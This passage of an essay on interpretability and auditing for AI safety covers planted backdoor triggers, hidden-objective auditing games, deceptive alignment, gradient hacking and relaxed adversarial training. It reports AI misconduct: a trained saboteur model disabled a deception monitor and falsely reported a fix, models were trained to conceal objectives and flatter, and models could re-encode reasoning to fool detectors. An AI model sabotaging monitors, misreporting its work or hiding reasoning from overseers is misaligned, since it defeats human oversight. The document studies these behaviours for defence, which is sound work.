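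h = max(0, dog + cat − 1),

where "dog" and "cat" are 1 if the animal is present and 0 if it isn't. With one animal h is 0, and with both it is 1. The attacker then gives h a weight of 10 in the rifle score, enough to beat every other label.

The auditor lists the neurons that contribute most to the rifle score. Most of them respond to gun parts such as barrels and stocks, but h has a large weight and no obvious connection with guns. One layer further back, the auditor finds that h gets positive input from a neuron for dogs' heads and another for cats' faces, and that neither alone is enough to activate h. The auditor can now describe the alteration and predict that deleting one weight, from h to the rifle score, will repair the network without affecting how it labels real rifles. An auditor who didn't know to begin with rifles might have to do this for all thousand labels, but a program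 could produce the lists.

Polysemantic neurons would make the trigger harder to identify. Suppose h gets its "cat" input from the InceptionV1 neuron that also fires for the fronts of cars. The weights would then fit a dog-plus-car trigger as well as a dog-plus-cat one. InceptionV1 also spreads its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, so a car alone might supply both inputs. The attacker would then have unintentionally built a network that misclassifies some cars as rifles.

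The auditor also has no copy of the original network for comparison. An untouched network already contains odd connections, so an auditor who finds one has to decide whether a colleague planted it or it arose in training. An attacker who retrains the network on mislabelled pictures, instead of editing it by hand, may change many weights slightly and leave no single neuron like h to find.

Developers outside the game usually do have earlier versions of their model. The Clarity team was working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare two models and describe their differences in terms of concepts. Hubinger hoped it could also track how a model changes during training.

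Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, asked how well the auditors had done. Their results mattered because the game was supposed to show whether interpretability was becoming useful for safety. When Hubinger returned to the game in August 2021, he quoted its 2019 description but gave no scores from the Clarity team.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

The circuits articles proposed a related test, predicting the effect of editing a circuit's weights. Olah and colleagues planned to try this on the dog-head circuit in a later article. The team's successes by 2021, removing the dog-head neuron and building curve detectors by hand, involved parts of the network that the researchers had already picked out and studied, whereas an auditor's main difficulty is finding the right part.

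The vision work came closer to a real audit with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training moved the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a picture, someone writes a caption for each possible label, and CLIP picks the caption whose list is closest to the picture's.

Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI studied CLIP's neurons in 2021 and found many that respond to the same idea in several forms. One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the word "spider" written in the picture. They also found neurons that no one had planted but that most people would want an auditor to report, such as one for terrorism that also responds to the Middle East and one for immigration that also responds to Latin America.

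CLIP is easy to mislead because it responds so strongly to writing. Goh's team taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple. CLIP had correctly labelled the apple a Granny Smith, but with the paper attached, it labelled the apple an iPod with near certainty. Stanislav Fort then tested the effect on a standard set of small pictures. Adding a handwritten sticker with the correct label raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37 per cent to 100.

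Rohin Shah found the failure interesting but thought people were describing it wrongly. CLIP had to assign a single label to a picture of an apple with "iPod" written on it, and it might well represent both the apple and the word but still output "iPod", so Shah warned against saying that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod. A reader soon pointed him to evidence that better-worded captions make the mistake much rarer, and Shah took this to show that CLIP does register the apple.

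The flaw was real, because anyone with a pen could fool a system that used CLIP in this way. But developers who concluded that CLIP was bad at recognising apples might have wasted their second attempt by training it on more images of fruit, when rewriting the captions would have helped a good deal.

CLIP can often tell whether a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers couldn't find a San Francisco neuron, or any obvious combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city". So an auditor who finds no neuron for a dangerous ability can't conclude that the model lacks the ability.

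### A game for language models

In August 2021, Hubinger proposed playing the game with language models and adding a judge. The judge writes down how the model should behave, for example by continuing any text as an average person on the internet would. The attacker tries to produce a model that breaks this specification as badly as possible without the auditor noticing. The auditor can examine the model's internals, but not its training data or the original model, and has to describe what is wrong. The judge then scores the description.

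In one of his examples, the attacker trains a model further on media from one side of politics. The auditor notices only that the model talks about politics too much and gets a medium-low score. In another, the attacker teaches the model false facts about capital cities, and the auditor gets a high score for finding them by examining what the model has stored.

Hubinger let the auditor run the model on almost any text, whereas the Clarity team's rules had restricted this. He wanted auditors to use interpretability tools because they were useful, rather than because the rules banned everything else. The attacker therefore had to plant flaws that testing wouldn't find. If this was too hard, the judge could limit the auditor's ordinary test material to one source, such as Reddit, and let the attacker plant a flaw that appears only on text from elsewhere.

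He chose language models because he expected them to be closer to artificial general intelligence than anything else researchers could then study, and because he wanted to automate the auditor, which would have to write its findings in words. Developers could start by making many altered models, pairing each with a description of the alteration, and training a language model to produce the description from the altered model. Once its reports were reasonable, people would rate them, and developers would train it further to get higher ratings.

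The aim was what Hubinger called worst-case transparency, in which an auditor knows whether they have failed to understand anything important about a model. Interpretability researchers had mostly shown that they could understand some things about a model very well, such as the curve detectors. Hubinger was ultimately concerned with models that might deceive their overseers, but auditors need worst-case transparency just as much for models that are not deceptive.

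A commenter raised the problem of false alarms. An auditor examining the language model GPT-3 might report that it gets the relative sizes of paperclips and staples wrong, along with millions of other failures the attacker didn't cause. Hubinger agreed that this needed to be handled and suggested some ways to do it. The problem seems worse outside the game, where no one has planted a flaw to find and the auditor has to decide which of a model's many faults matter.

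Shah liked the game as a benchmark but thought automation looked quite intractable with the models of the time. Hubinger expected even a failure to be useful, because it would identify a specific kind of flaw that no automated auditor could find. Progress was slow, at least in public. GreaterWrong's *AI Auditing*, an index of forum posts on the subject, lists a July 2024 post in which a user asked what progress anyone had made on automated auditing and received one comment.

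### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of a game much like the one Hubinger had proposed. GreaterWrong lists Olah and Hubinger among the co-authors. The team had trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, standing in for human raters. The language model had learned what these programs supposedly rate highly and tried to provide it, even where users would not want it to. It could state this objective but had been trained not to admit to it.

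According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send it messages and read the replies, and did not find the objective despite a lot of effort.

This was a success for auditing, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the winning teams had the training data as well as the weights. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) lists as a weakness of the game that the training documents more or less explicitly describe the model's problem. An auditor who finds one of these documents understands most of the problem without looking at any activations. Hubinger's 2021 rules had withheld the training data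 from the auditor.

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the hidden flaw. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how the company avoided this problem in July 2025 by having AI agents play instead. An investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used interpretability to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

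A single run found the hidden objective 13 per cent of the time. The agent tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42 per cent. If runs are independent, at least one of four will succeed about 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Pooling many runs therefore did about as well as four runs would have with a judge who always recognised the right answer, which suggests that recognising it was a large part of the difficulty.

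The researchers also gave the agent different sets of tools and compared how well it did. Interpretability and a flexible search of the training data helped the most. Marks thought this might be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability was becoming useful for alignment. However, the researchers had developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, and they had only one altered model of this quality. Marks estimated that making that model had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work.

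### Fifty-six altered models

A larger comparison was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, into a language model in four ways. They also trained the resulting 56 models not to confess when asked. An AI agent then ran more than 11,000 audits, auditing every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was right.

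The agent succeeded about 37 per cent of the time using only conversation. The best tools raised this above 50 per cent without looking inside the model. They used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, ran them all, and gave the agent the results. One altered model, for example, gave gushing feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent usually missed this in conversation. But when the tool had the altered model write messages that a user might send, some began with the user saying they worked at Anthropic. Sending these messages back to the model revealed the flattery.

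Interpretability tools had mixed results, and helped mainly with models that were easier to audit anyway. The best tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, it beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. For the model that opposed AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 0 to 88 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton had used to find missing curve detectors, were less useful overall. They helped with some versions of the model that opposed regulation, where the most active features on 50 ordinary prompts included ones for "regulatory frameworks" and "AI safety policy", which gave the agent topics to ask about.

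These results suggest that interpretability can be useful even if it does worse on average, because it sometimes finds a flaw that conversation never reveals. In a 2025 comment on Marks's post, Fabien Roger had made a similar guess that a given method would usually find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never. He therefore suggested that researchers look for a new trick for each kind of flaw and not worry much about raising a success rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

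Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent that used it. They checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour, then whether the agent did better with the tool. Often the agent did no better. It might use the tool five or ten times and go back to chatting, or follow up a false lead. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an ordinary quirk. A human auditor might do better with the same evidence, so the low scores for interpretability partly reflect the agent's limitations.

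A more basic weakness of all these games is that researchers planted the flaws. A planted flaw gives the auditor a known answer to find, but it may also leave traces that a natural flaw wouldn't. In AuditBench, models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. Marks suggested also testing auditors on unintended flaws that users discovered only after release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. This would at least show whether an audit could have caught those flaws before release.

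Richard Ngo objected to measuring progress by how often an auditing agent wins. He thought a bad metric is worse than none, because junior researchers will try to raise their score instead of understanding how models go wrong. Marks replied that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Both could cite the circuits work, which produced a lot of understanding without a benchmark but left Filan asking how the auditors had done.

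### Audits before release

By 2025 developers were inspecting models before release much as Olah had hoped, though they relied mostly on evidence from behaviour. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 for sycophancy, hidden goals and similar problems before releasing it. The investigator agent, which had interpretability tools, found some notable behaviours. But the findings in the published assessment came from a different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. Those findings included the "spiritual bliss" state, a tendency to drift into spiritual themes in long conversations. In Anthropic's tests on models with planted behaviours, this second agent found seven out of ten.

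Anthropic later audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and cited its audits as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether the audits were reliable evidence of this. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to work out which models were which.

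He got all five right. His verdict on the saboteurs included "Would try hard to block broad deployment", which is the decision the mulligan depends on. The test was small, since someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing which they were. But the evidence was clear. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored other AI systems for deception, one saboteur made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported that it had fixed the problem.

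The automated agent alone flagged only one of the three. It had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging thousands of scores hid it, because even the harmless models in this test behaved erratically. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The method that Treutlein and colleagues describe relied on the models' behavior and written reasoning and used no interpretability tools.

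The most direct evidence that pre-release audits work supports behavioural testing. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) complains that interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action". Barez wants experts in fields outside AI to be able to question a model, get an explanation in their own terms and order a specific correction. If that worked, developers who found a flaw could repair the model they had and would have to start over less often.

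## Could inspection catch a model that is trying to deceive?

Sam Bowman could pick out Anthropic's three saboteurs partly because nobody had trained them to hide. A deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training so that developers will deploy it unchanged, would be much harder to catch. Many safety researchers wanted interpretability largely to catch such models, but the circuits results are only indirect evidence that it could. InceptionV1, an image classifier, had no objective of its own and no reason to mislead the people studying it, so reading its weights correctly couldn't show that anyone can read a network that works against them. The results did make it more believable that people could one day understand most of a network, but the argument in 2020 was about the part they might still not understand.

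### The unexplained 5 per cent

A commenter on Hubinger's March 2020 post recommending *Zoom In* worried that researchers would get very good at telling stories about what 95 per cent of a network's weights do, while the other 5 per cent hid something important, such as deception or a mesa-optimizer. The 95 per cent figure was generous, since Olah counted only about 30 per cent of InceptionV1's neurons as understood. But even 5 per cent of InceptionV1's weights could hold a large circuit, since that would be about five times as many weights as the whole curve circuit has.

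One reply was to discard the unexplained 5 per cent. If researchers understand the algorithms in the other 95 per cent, they can rewrite them from scratch, as Olah did for the curve detectors, and get a program with no unexplained parts. They can then measure how much worse it performs than the original. A big drop would count against the circuits approach, because it would mean the researchers had understood less than they thought.

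Using the rebuilt program in place of the original deals with the worry, because whatever was in the missing 5 per cent of the weights is gone. But if the rebuilt program does just as well on every test, that doesn't show that the original is safe to deploy. A deceptive model behaves well on tests, so the weights that would make it misbehave later may contribute nothing to its score now. Deleting them would then affect the score no more than deleting harmless weights would.

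Developers would often prefer the original model, because the rebuilt version would probably be weaker. The autoencoder replacement, for example, lost most of a model's effective compute. The commenter who suggested rebuilding also admitted that it would not remove every safety concern. A faithful copy of the understood part could still be dangerous. Another writer on alignment later argued that a model might learn general ways of thinking, none of which looks deceptive in isolation, and combine them to deceive people because deception works.

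Another commenter hoped to shrink the unexplained part. Once researchers know what makes readable circuits form, they could add a term to the loss that rewards them, and perhaps raise the explained share from 95 per cent to 99.9. The commenter thought one could then believe that the rest doesn't matter. But even 0.1 per cent of a trillion-weight network is a billion weights, 20,000 times the size of the curve circuit. The new term would also reward anything that scores well on the chosen measure of readability, even if people can't read it.

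### Can important things be obscure by accident?

Hubinger himself replied that a structure as large as optimization or deceptive thinking would stay in the unexplained part of a network only if something were actively obscuring it. The usual example is gradient hacking, in which a model predicts how training will change its weights and acts to steer those changes. Hubinger said he was only hypothesizing, but he thought such large structures were quite unlikely to end up obscure by chance. If he is right, understanding 95 per cent of a network may be enough, provided developers start looking before the model can obscure anything.

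Another commenter wasn't convinced. Research on adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes that fool a classifier, suggested that networks rely on some patterns that people cannot see, even though nothing is hiding them. The open question was whether people could also fail to see "really big stuff". The commenter gave the example of an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward as its memory. An LSTM might implement a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few states and switches between them by fixed rules.

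To track whether a quotation is still open, for instance, a network needs two states, and each quotation mark switches it from one to the other. A diagram of this needs only two circles and two arrows. But in an LSTM with a thousand memory values, each state could be a pattern across all of them, and a researcher who looked at the values one by one would see nothing like a switch.

InceptionV1 provides some support for this objection. It spread its car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which shows that a concept can become obscure without anyone trying to hide it. A search procedure has more parts than a concept, because it has to propose options, score them and compare the scores, so an inspector has more chances to notice it. Hubinger's hypothesis is therefore plausible, but the vision work couldn't test it, because image classifiers are not generally optimizers.

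### Catching deception or preventing it

Hubinger did not expect inspectors to catch a model that had already become deceptive. In a November 2019 discussion, he wrote that anyone who has to work out whether an arbitrary model is deceptive has already lost.

Hubinger argued in May 2020, in the same overview that assessed microscope AI, that inspection after training could quite plausibly catch a model that had learned a wrong objective and wasn't hiding it, like the maze agent that heads for red things. Inspection seemed unlikely to catch a deceptive model, because tools that still work when a model is trying to defeat them could be very difficult to build. Any readable summary of a network leaves something out, and a model that understood the tools could hide its plans in what they omit. Even an overseer more capable than the model might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding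 it.

One participant in the 2019 discussion thought this was too pessimistic, at least if the model isn't much smarter than its overseers. They suggested training a detector directly to recognise deception, without a separate tool to summarise the network for it. Another participant asked what examples the detector would learn from, and why it should then work on real deceptive models.

Hubinger preferred to prevent deception from arising. Training changes a model gradually, so there should be a period in which it is heading towards deception but can't yet hide anything. Overseers who notice the change during that period can correct it before the model becomes a capable deceiver. The Alignment Newsletter's summariser agreed that this could be far easier than detecting deception in arbitrary models, if deception develops slowly. The advantage would disappear if a model could become a skilled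 deceiver between checks.

In some of the plans in Hubinger's overview, a person periodically inspects the model with help from an earlier version of it. If an inspection finds a problem, developers can search their saved versions for the point where it began, then retrain from just before that point. By halving the range each time, they can search a thousand versions in about ten inspections. However, a model that became deceptive between inspections might already have started to hide it by the next one, so Hubinger also considered making inspection part of training.

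### Relaxed adversarial training

Good behaviour during training is surprisingly weak evidence even about a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considered a model that misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step. If every value of that probability is equally likely to begin with, then after n good steps the chance of at least one bad step in the next m is

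m / (n + m + 1).

After a million good steps, the chance of trouble in the next million is about half, or lower under a less cautious starting assumption. But a deceptive model is a worse case, because it waits to misbehave until it can tell that training is over, rather than misbehaving at random.

Adversarial training is a standard way to look for rare failures. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the training program penalises the model for each one. Paul Christiano pointed out that this fails when nobody can construct the input. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit product of two primes that nobody knew in 2019. A model could behave well until it sees those primes, which it can check with one multiplication. The adversary can't produce them, so training would never trigger the bad behaviour. Someone might well publish the primes years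 later, while the model is in use.

Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's job. It only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an example. An overseer then estimates two things: how likely the situation is to come up in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. Hubinger's penalty for the model is roughly

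the largest value, over all situations α, of P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α).

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the factors turn up and a 50 per cent chance that the model would then misbehave. This situation scores 0.01, the product of the two probabilities. A situation with a 90 per cent chance of coming up and a 0.1 per cent chance of misbehaviour scores 0.0009. The penalty is the higher score, 0.01. Training then lowers the penalty and the ordinary loss together.

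"Unacceptable" is meant to be a narrow category that excludes honest mistakes and doing nothing useful. The overseer is a person who can consult a copy of the model. If the model is already untrustworthy, the overseer could instead consult an older version that people still trust.

The overseer can't estimate the second probability by running the model, because nobody has the input. The estimate has to come from the model's internals, which is why the proposal treats transparency as its core problem. Under the proposal, the overseer starts out uncertain and becomes confident only if the model is transparent enough that any unacceptable behaviour would have been noticeable. An unexplained 5 per cent therefore counts against a model, which seems right. The proposal works only if some model is both readable enough to pass and good enough to compete, which Hubinger regarded as the most critical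 condition.

Relaxed adversarial training is an ambitious form of the third use on Olah's list, feedback on process. As a simple example of such feedback, suppose a classifier correctly labels photographs of boats by detecting water. Because its labels are right, the ordinary loss does not penalise this method. A trainer who can see a large weight from a water neuron to the "boat" score could penalise that weight before the network is ever shown a boat on land.

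The proposal calls for tools that can show what information a model contains, what most affects its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can create, and what objective it has, if any. The Clarity team had shown the first two on a small scale, for things like curves and dogs' heads, and had begun to predict the effects of changes to a circuit. The team could not practice finding an objective in InceptionV1 because the model had none.

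### A simpler thing to check

Deception is hard to look for directly because it can take many forms, so Hubinger suggested that the overseer verify a simpler condition that would rule it out, and offered myopia as a candidate. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what a person would say after consulting the model, rather than for the consequences the output will have.

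The robot in the nine-square grid shows why myopia would help. It obeys in training only so that it can go to B afterwards. A myopic robot, which considered only the current run, would go straight to B. It would still have the wrong objective, but the error would show up immediately and the training program would correct it. Hubinger reasoned that a model has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, so an overseer who catches the loss of myopia would not have to deal with deception.

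He presented this as a possibility, not as something the tools of 2020 could do. Checking for myopia may also be harder than the definition suggests. People plan ahead, so a model that predicts what a person would say has to work out consequences too, much as a model that predicts chess moves may have to search for good ones. The overseer would need to tell whether the model is calculating consequences to predict the person or to influence what happens next. Developers also now mostly want agents that carry out long tasks, and it is hard to see how an agent could do that without choosing its steps for their effects.

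### Models that only look transparent

Training a model to pass an inspection can either make the model safe or make the inspection stop working. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article, had already noted the risk of getting models that only look transparent. Hubinger described this risk as overfitting the oversight signal.

A small invented example shows how this could happen without any intent on the model's part. Suppose a tool detects deceptive thinking by computing 0.8A + 0.6B from the activations of two neurons. At first such thinking produces activations of 0.8 and 0.6, so the tool reads 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the training program penalises the model. One way to lower the reading is to remove the deceptive thinking. Another is to change how the neurons represent it, so that it produces activations of −0.6 and 0.8. The tool then reads −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, although the thinking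 is as strong as before. (These neurons can take negative values, unlike the ones in InceptionV1.)

A commenter on the 2019 proposal objected that a check in the loss could in effect train a model to be deceptively aligned. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the check has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Until then, developers would face ordinary overfitting, in which training blindly exploits flaws in the check, rather than a model deliberately trying to fool them. He thought this problem was solvable, especially if the check enforces something easy to verify, such as myopia.

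That difference is real, but blind exploitation can also be very effective. Training adjusts every weight in whatever direction lowers the penalty. If moving unwanted reasoning to where the tool can't detect it is easier than removing it, training will tend to move it. Hubinger also expected the danger to depend on what else the loss rewards. A model that learns to win a person's approval already has an incentive to fool that person, and may be more likely to obscure its internals than one that learns to imitate.

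Two years later, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger still wanted to watch models as they train, because developers who can't see how training changes a model's internal structure have to get that structure right on the first try. He thought that, of the things needed for AI to go well, transparency was the hardest to replace and the least likely to be solved by default.

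### Examples that nobody can label

By 2025, researchers were building deception detectors for language models, often as probes that read a model's activations. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples. The commenter had raised much the same problem in 2019.

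The dangerous kind of deception is strategic, meaning that the deceiver acts because of what someone else will come to believe. A poker player who bluffs is doing this, but a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining gets the door opened. One could test the dog by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice seems more like the dog than the poker player. The same may be true of many models that researchers have altered on purpose, and a detector that catches learned responses could miss strategic deception. This doubt also applies to auditing games, where the flaws are planted too.

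Role play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In MASK, a test of honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, and added stage directions about its own rigid posture. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have sent prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real users.

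A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

One possible way around these problems is to label a case as deceptive when the model writes down its intention to deceive. This works reasonably well for now, but a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise the writing, and could fail on a model that deceives without writing down its intention. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but then they have to establish whether the model really holds it, which is the original difficulty.

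Even perfect labels might not be enough, because a detector needs something consistent inside the model to detect. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's line of attack. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no feature for them, since each one can come separately out of its search for good moves. Smith and colleagues don't think language models are likely to work in exactly this way. But a real pattern in behaviour need not correspond to any feature, so it may not be possible to find deception as the Clarity team found curves.

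Smith and colleagues think strategic deception is identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, and they hope to learn more from agents whose actions can contradict what they say. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes another idea, in which testers ask the model whether it has answered everything as a fully informed user would expect, fill in "yes" as its reply, and check whether a detector registers that reply as a lie. It is not yet known whether such detectors are practical.

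Using a detector in training brings back the overfitting problem. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave on this, *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*.

Nanda had already argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability can't give near-certainty and should aim instead to improve the odds of catching a misaligned model. It can do this because it may fail in different cases from other methods. Suppose that questioning a model misses deception 20 per cent of the time and a probe misses it 50 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it only 10 per cent of the time, but if the probe fails in every case where questioning fails, it adds nothing. This is a sensible reason to use imperfect tools, although a model trying to evade both checks would make their failures less independent.

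### Oversight in late 2026

By 2025, Hubinger's worries from 2019 had eased somewhat for existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

Developers meanwhile rely heavily on monitors, which are often AI systems that read another system's actions and written reasoning and try to stop it before it does harm. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

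This strengthens the case for trying to read a model's internals, because monitors that rely on actions and written reasoning are likely to miss more. It is not evidence that anyone can yet read those internals well enough.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without the company's knowledge. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, the particular training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. It also acknowledges that models may be aware they are being evaluated more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would also be a problem for Hubinger's plan, which depends on catching deception as it begins.

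METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, but made no redactions.

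## Would the methods carry over to larger and different models?

Anthropic's risk report covers large language models that often work as agents. To inspect these models with the methods of the Circuits thread, researchers would need those methods to also work on networks far larger than InceptionV1 and built quite differently.

In the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that people often answered his optimism by saying he may be making progress on vision models, but models with some property X are different. Common examples of X were having no visual features, carrying memory from one step to the next (recurrence), learning from rewards for actions (reinforcement learning), planning, being very large, and working with language. Olah found the concern reasonable, though more so for some of these properties than for others, and accepted that the work might never help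 with more powerful systems.

He replied that in 2013 nobody, as far as he knew, had expected this much progress on vision models, and many people had thought it impossible to really understand them. Critics who name a harder kind of model after every success can make the problem look hopeless whatever researchers achieve. This warning is fair, but it gives little reason to think that any particular item on the list will be easy.

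### 175 billion weights

The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, enough for 3.5 million circuits of that size. Rohin Shah made a similar comparison and also wondered whether language has anything like the symmetry that made the curve detectors tractable.

Symmetry reduced the work of understanding the curve circuit by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of 1,000 separate weights. If GPT-3 had no such symmetry, understanding its 175 billion weights would take 175 million times as much work.

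Daniel Filan wrote in his review that the team had manually inspected the weights and neurons, "an approach that I do not expect to scale". Olah agreed in his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours that size was the main downside of circuits, but he saw several ways around it. Larger models might have clearer features, and researchers might find more motifs, a term he took from systems biology for repeated patterns like the rotated copies of the curve detectors.

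Networks also seemed to have larger structures, such as clusters of neurons with similar functions, which reminded Olah of tissues in a body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem doesn't need to study the foot, inspectors worried about manipulation could closely examine the part of a model that handles social reasoning and skip the part that recognises fruit. This would save a lot of work, but inspectors would need to know where to look, and a planted flaw like the dog-and-cat trigger in the auditing game could be in a part that nobody thought to check.

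Society could also assign more people to the problem. Olah thought that a thousand people auditing an important model didn't seem crazy, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested 10,000 or even 100,000. If GPT-3 had as much symmetry as the curve circuit and one person could work out a circuit of 50,000 weights in a month, a thousand people would need about 290 years to audit it, and 100,000 would need just under three. The larger effort is conceivable for a system that runs much of the economy, but the developers would probably have replaced the system by the time the audit was finished.

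Olah considered automation a good fallback but not his favourite option, because he liked the idea of people understanding things for themselves. He also worried that proposals for automation combined immature ideas from alignment with immature ideas about circuits, and so could fail in more ways.

### Olah's graph

Olah's hope that larger models would have clearer features came from a graph he liked to draw, which plots how easily people can interpret a model against how strong the model is. The line starts high because very simple models are easy to read, such as a formula that predicts a house's price by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another. It then dips because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. It rises again as models become able to represent the full concepts, and peaks at around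 human-level performance. After that it falls, as the concepts remain crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

The commenter Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the graph. Olah said he could only speculate unless he spent a lot of time studying it. He assumed it had abstractions that human players lacked, and hoped people could still understand them with some effort.

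The post's only evidence for the rising part of the graph is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Two models are far too few to establish a curve with a dip and a peak, and neither is evidence of what happens beyond human level. They differ in design as well as strength. InceptionV1 has only about a tenth as many weights as AlexNet, so the comparison doesn't show that bigger networks are easier to interpret.

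It is also hard to say where "human level" falls on the horizontal axis. Sharkey and colleagues cite research in which a model 1 per cent the size of GPT-3 predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) better than people did, although it was much worse than people at most other things. Alien methods can also appear in weaker models. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock, by using Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood its method only afterwards. This counts against the neat shape of the graph, but it is encouraging that people were able to work out an alien method.

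### A network that plays a video game

In the 2021 interview, Olah mentioned more rigorous evidence, from a study of reinforcement learning, that better models are easier to read. Reinforcement learning was also on his list, and in 2019 he had told Ofer that agents trained this way could cause a much wider range of accidents than models trained on fixed data.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). In this game, a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The network takes in one 64×64-pixel image at a time and outputs a probability for each possible action. It also estimates its chance of finishing the level, with a slight discount for later success.

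To find out what raised or lowered this estimate, the researchers divided it among the activations in one layer. If F is the estimate and aᵢ is one activation, the share belonging to aᵢ is

aᵢ × (the average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations grow from zero to their actual values).

For example, if F = A × B and the two activations are 2 and 3, each gets a share of 3, and the shares add up to F's value of 6. The researchers then looked for directions that captured most of the shares, and found directions for coins, saws and enemies moving left.

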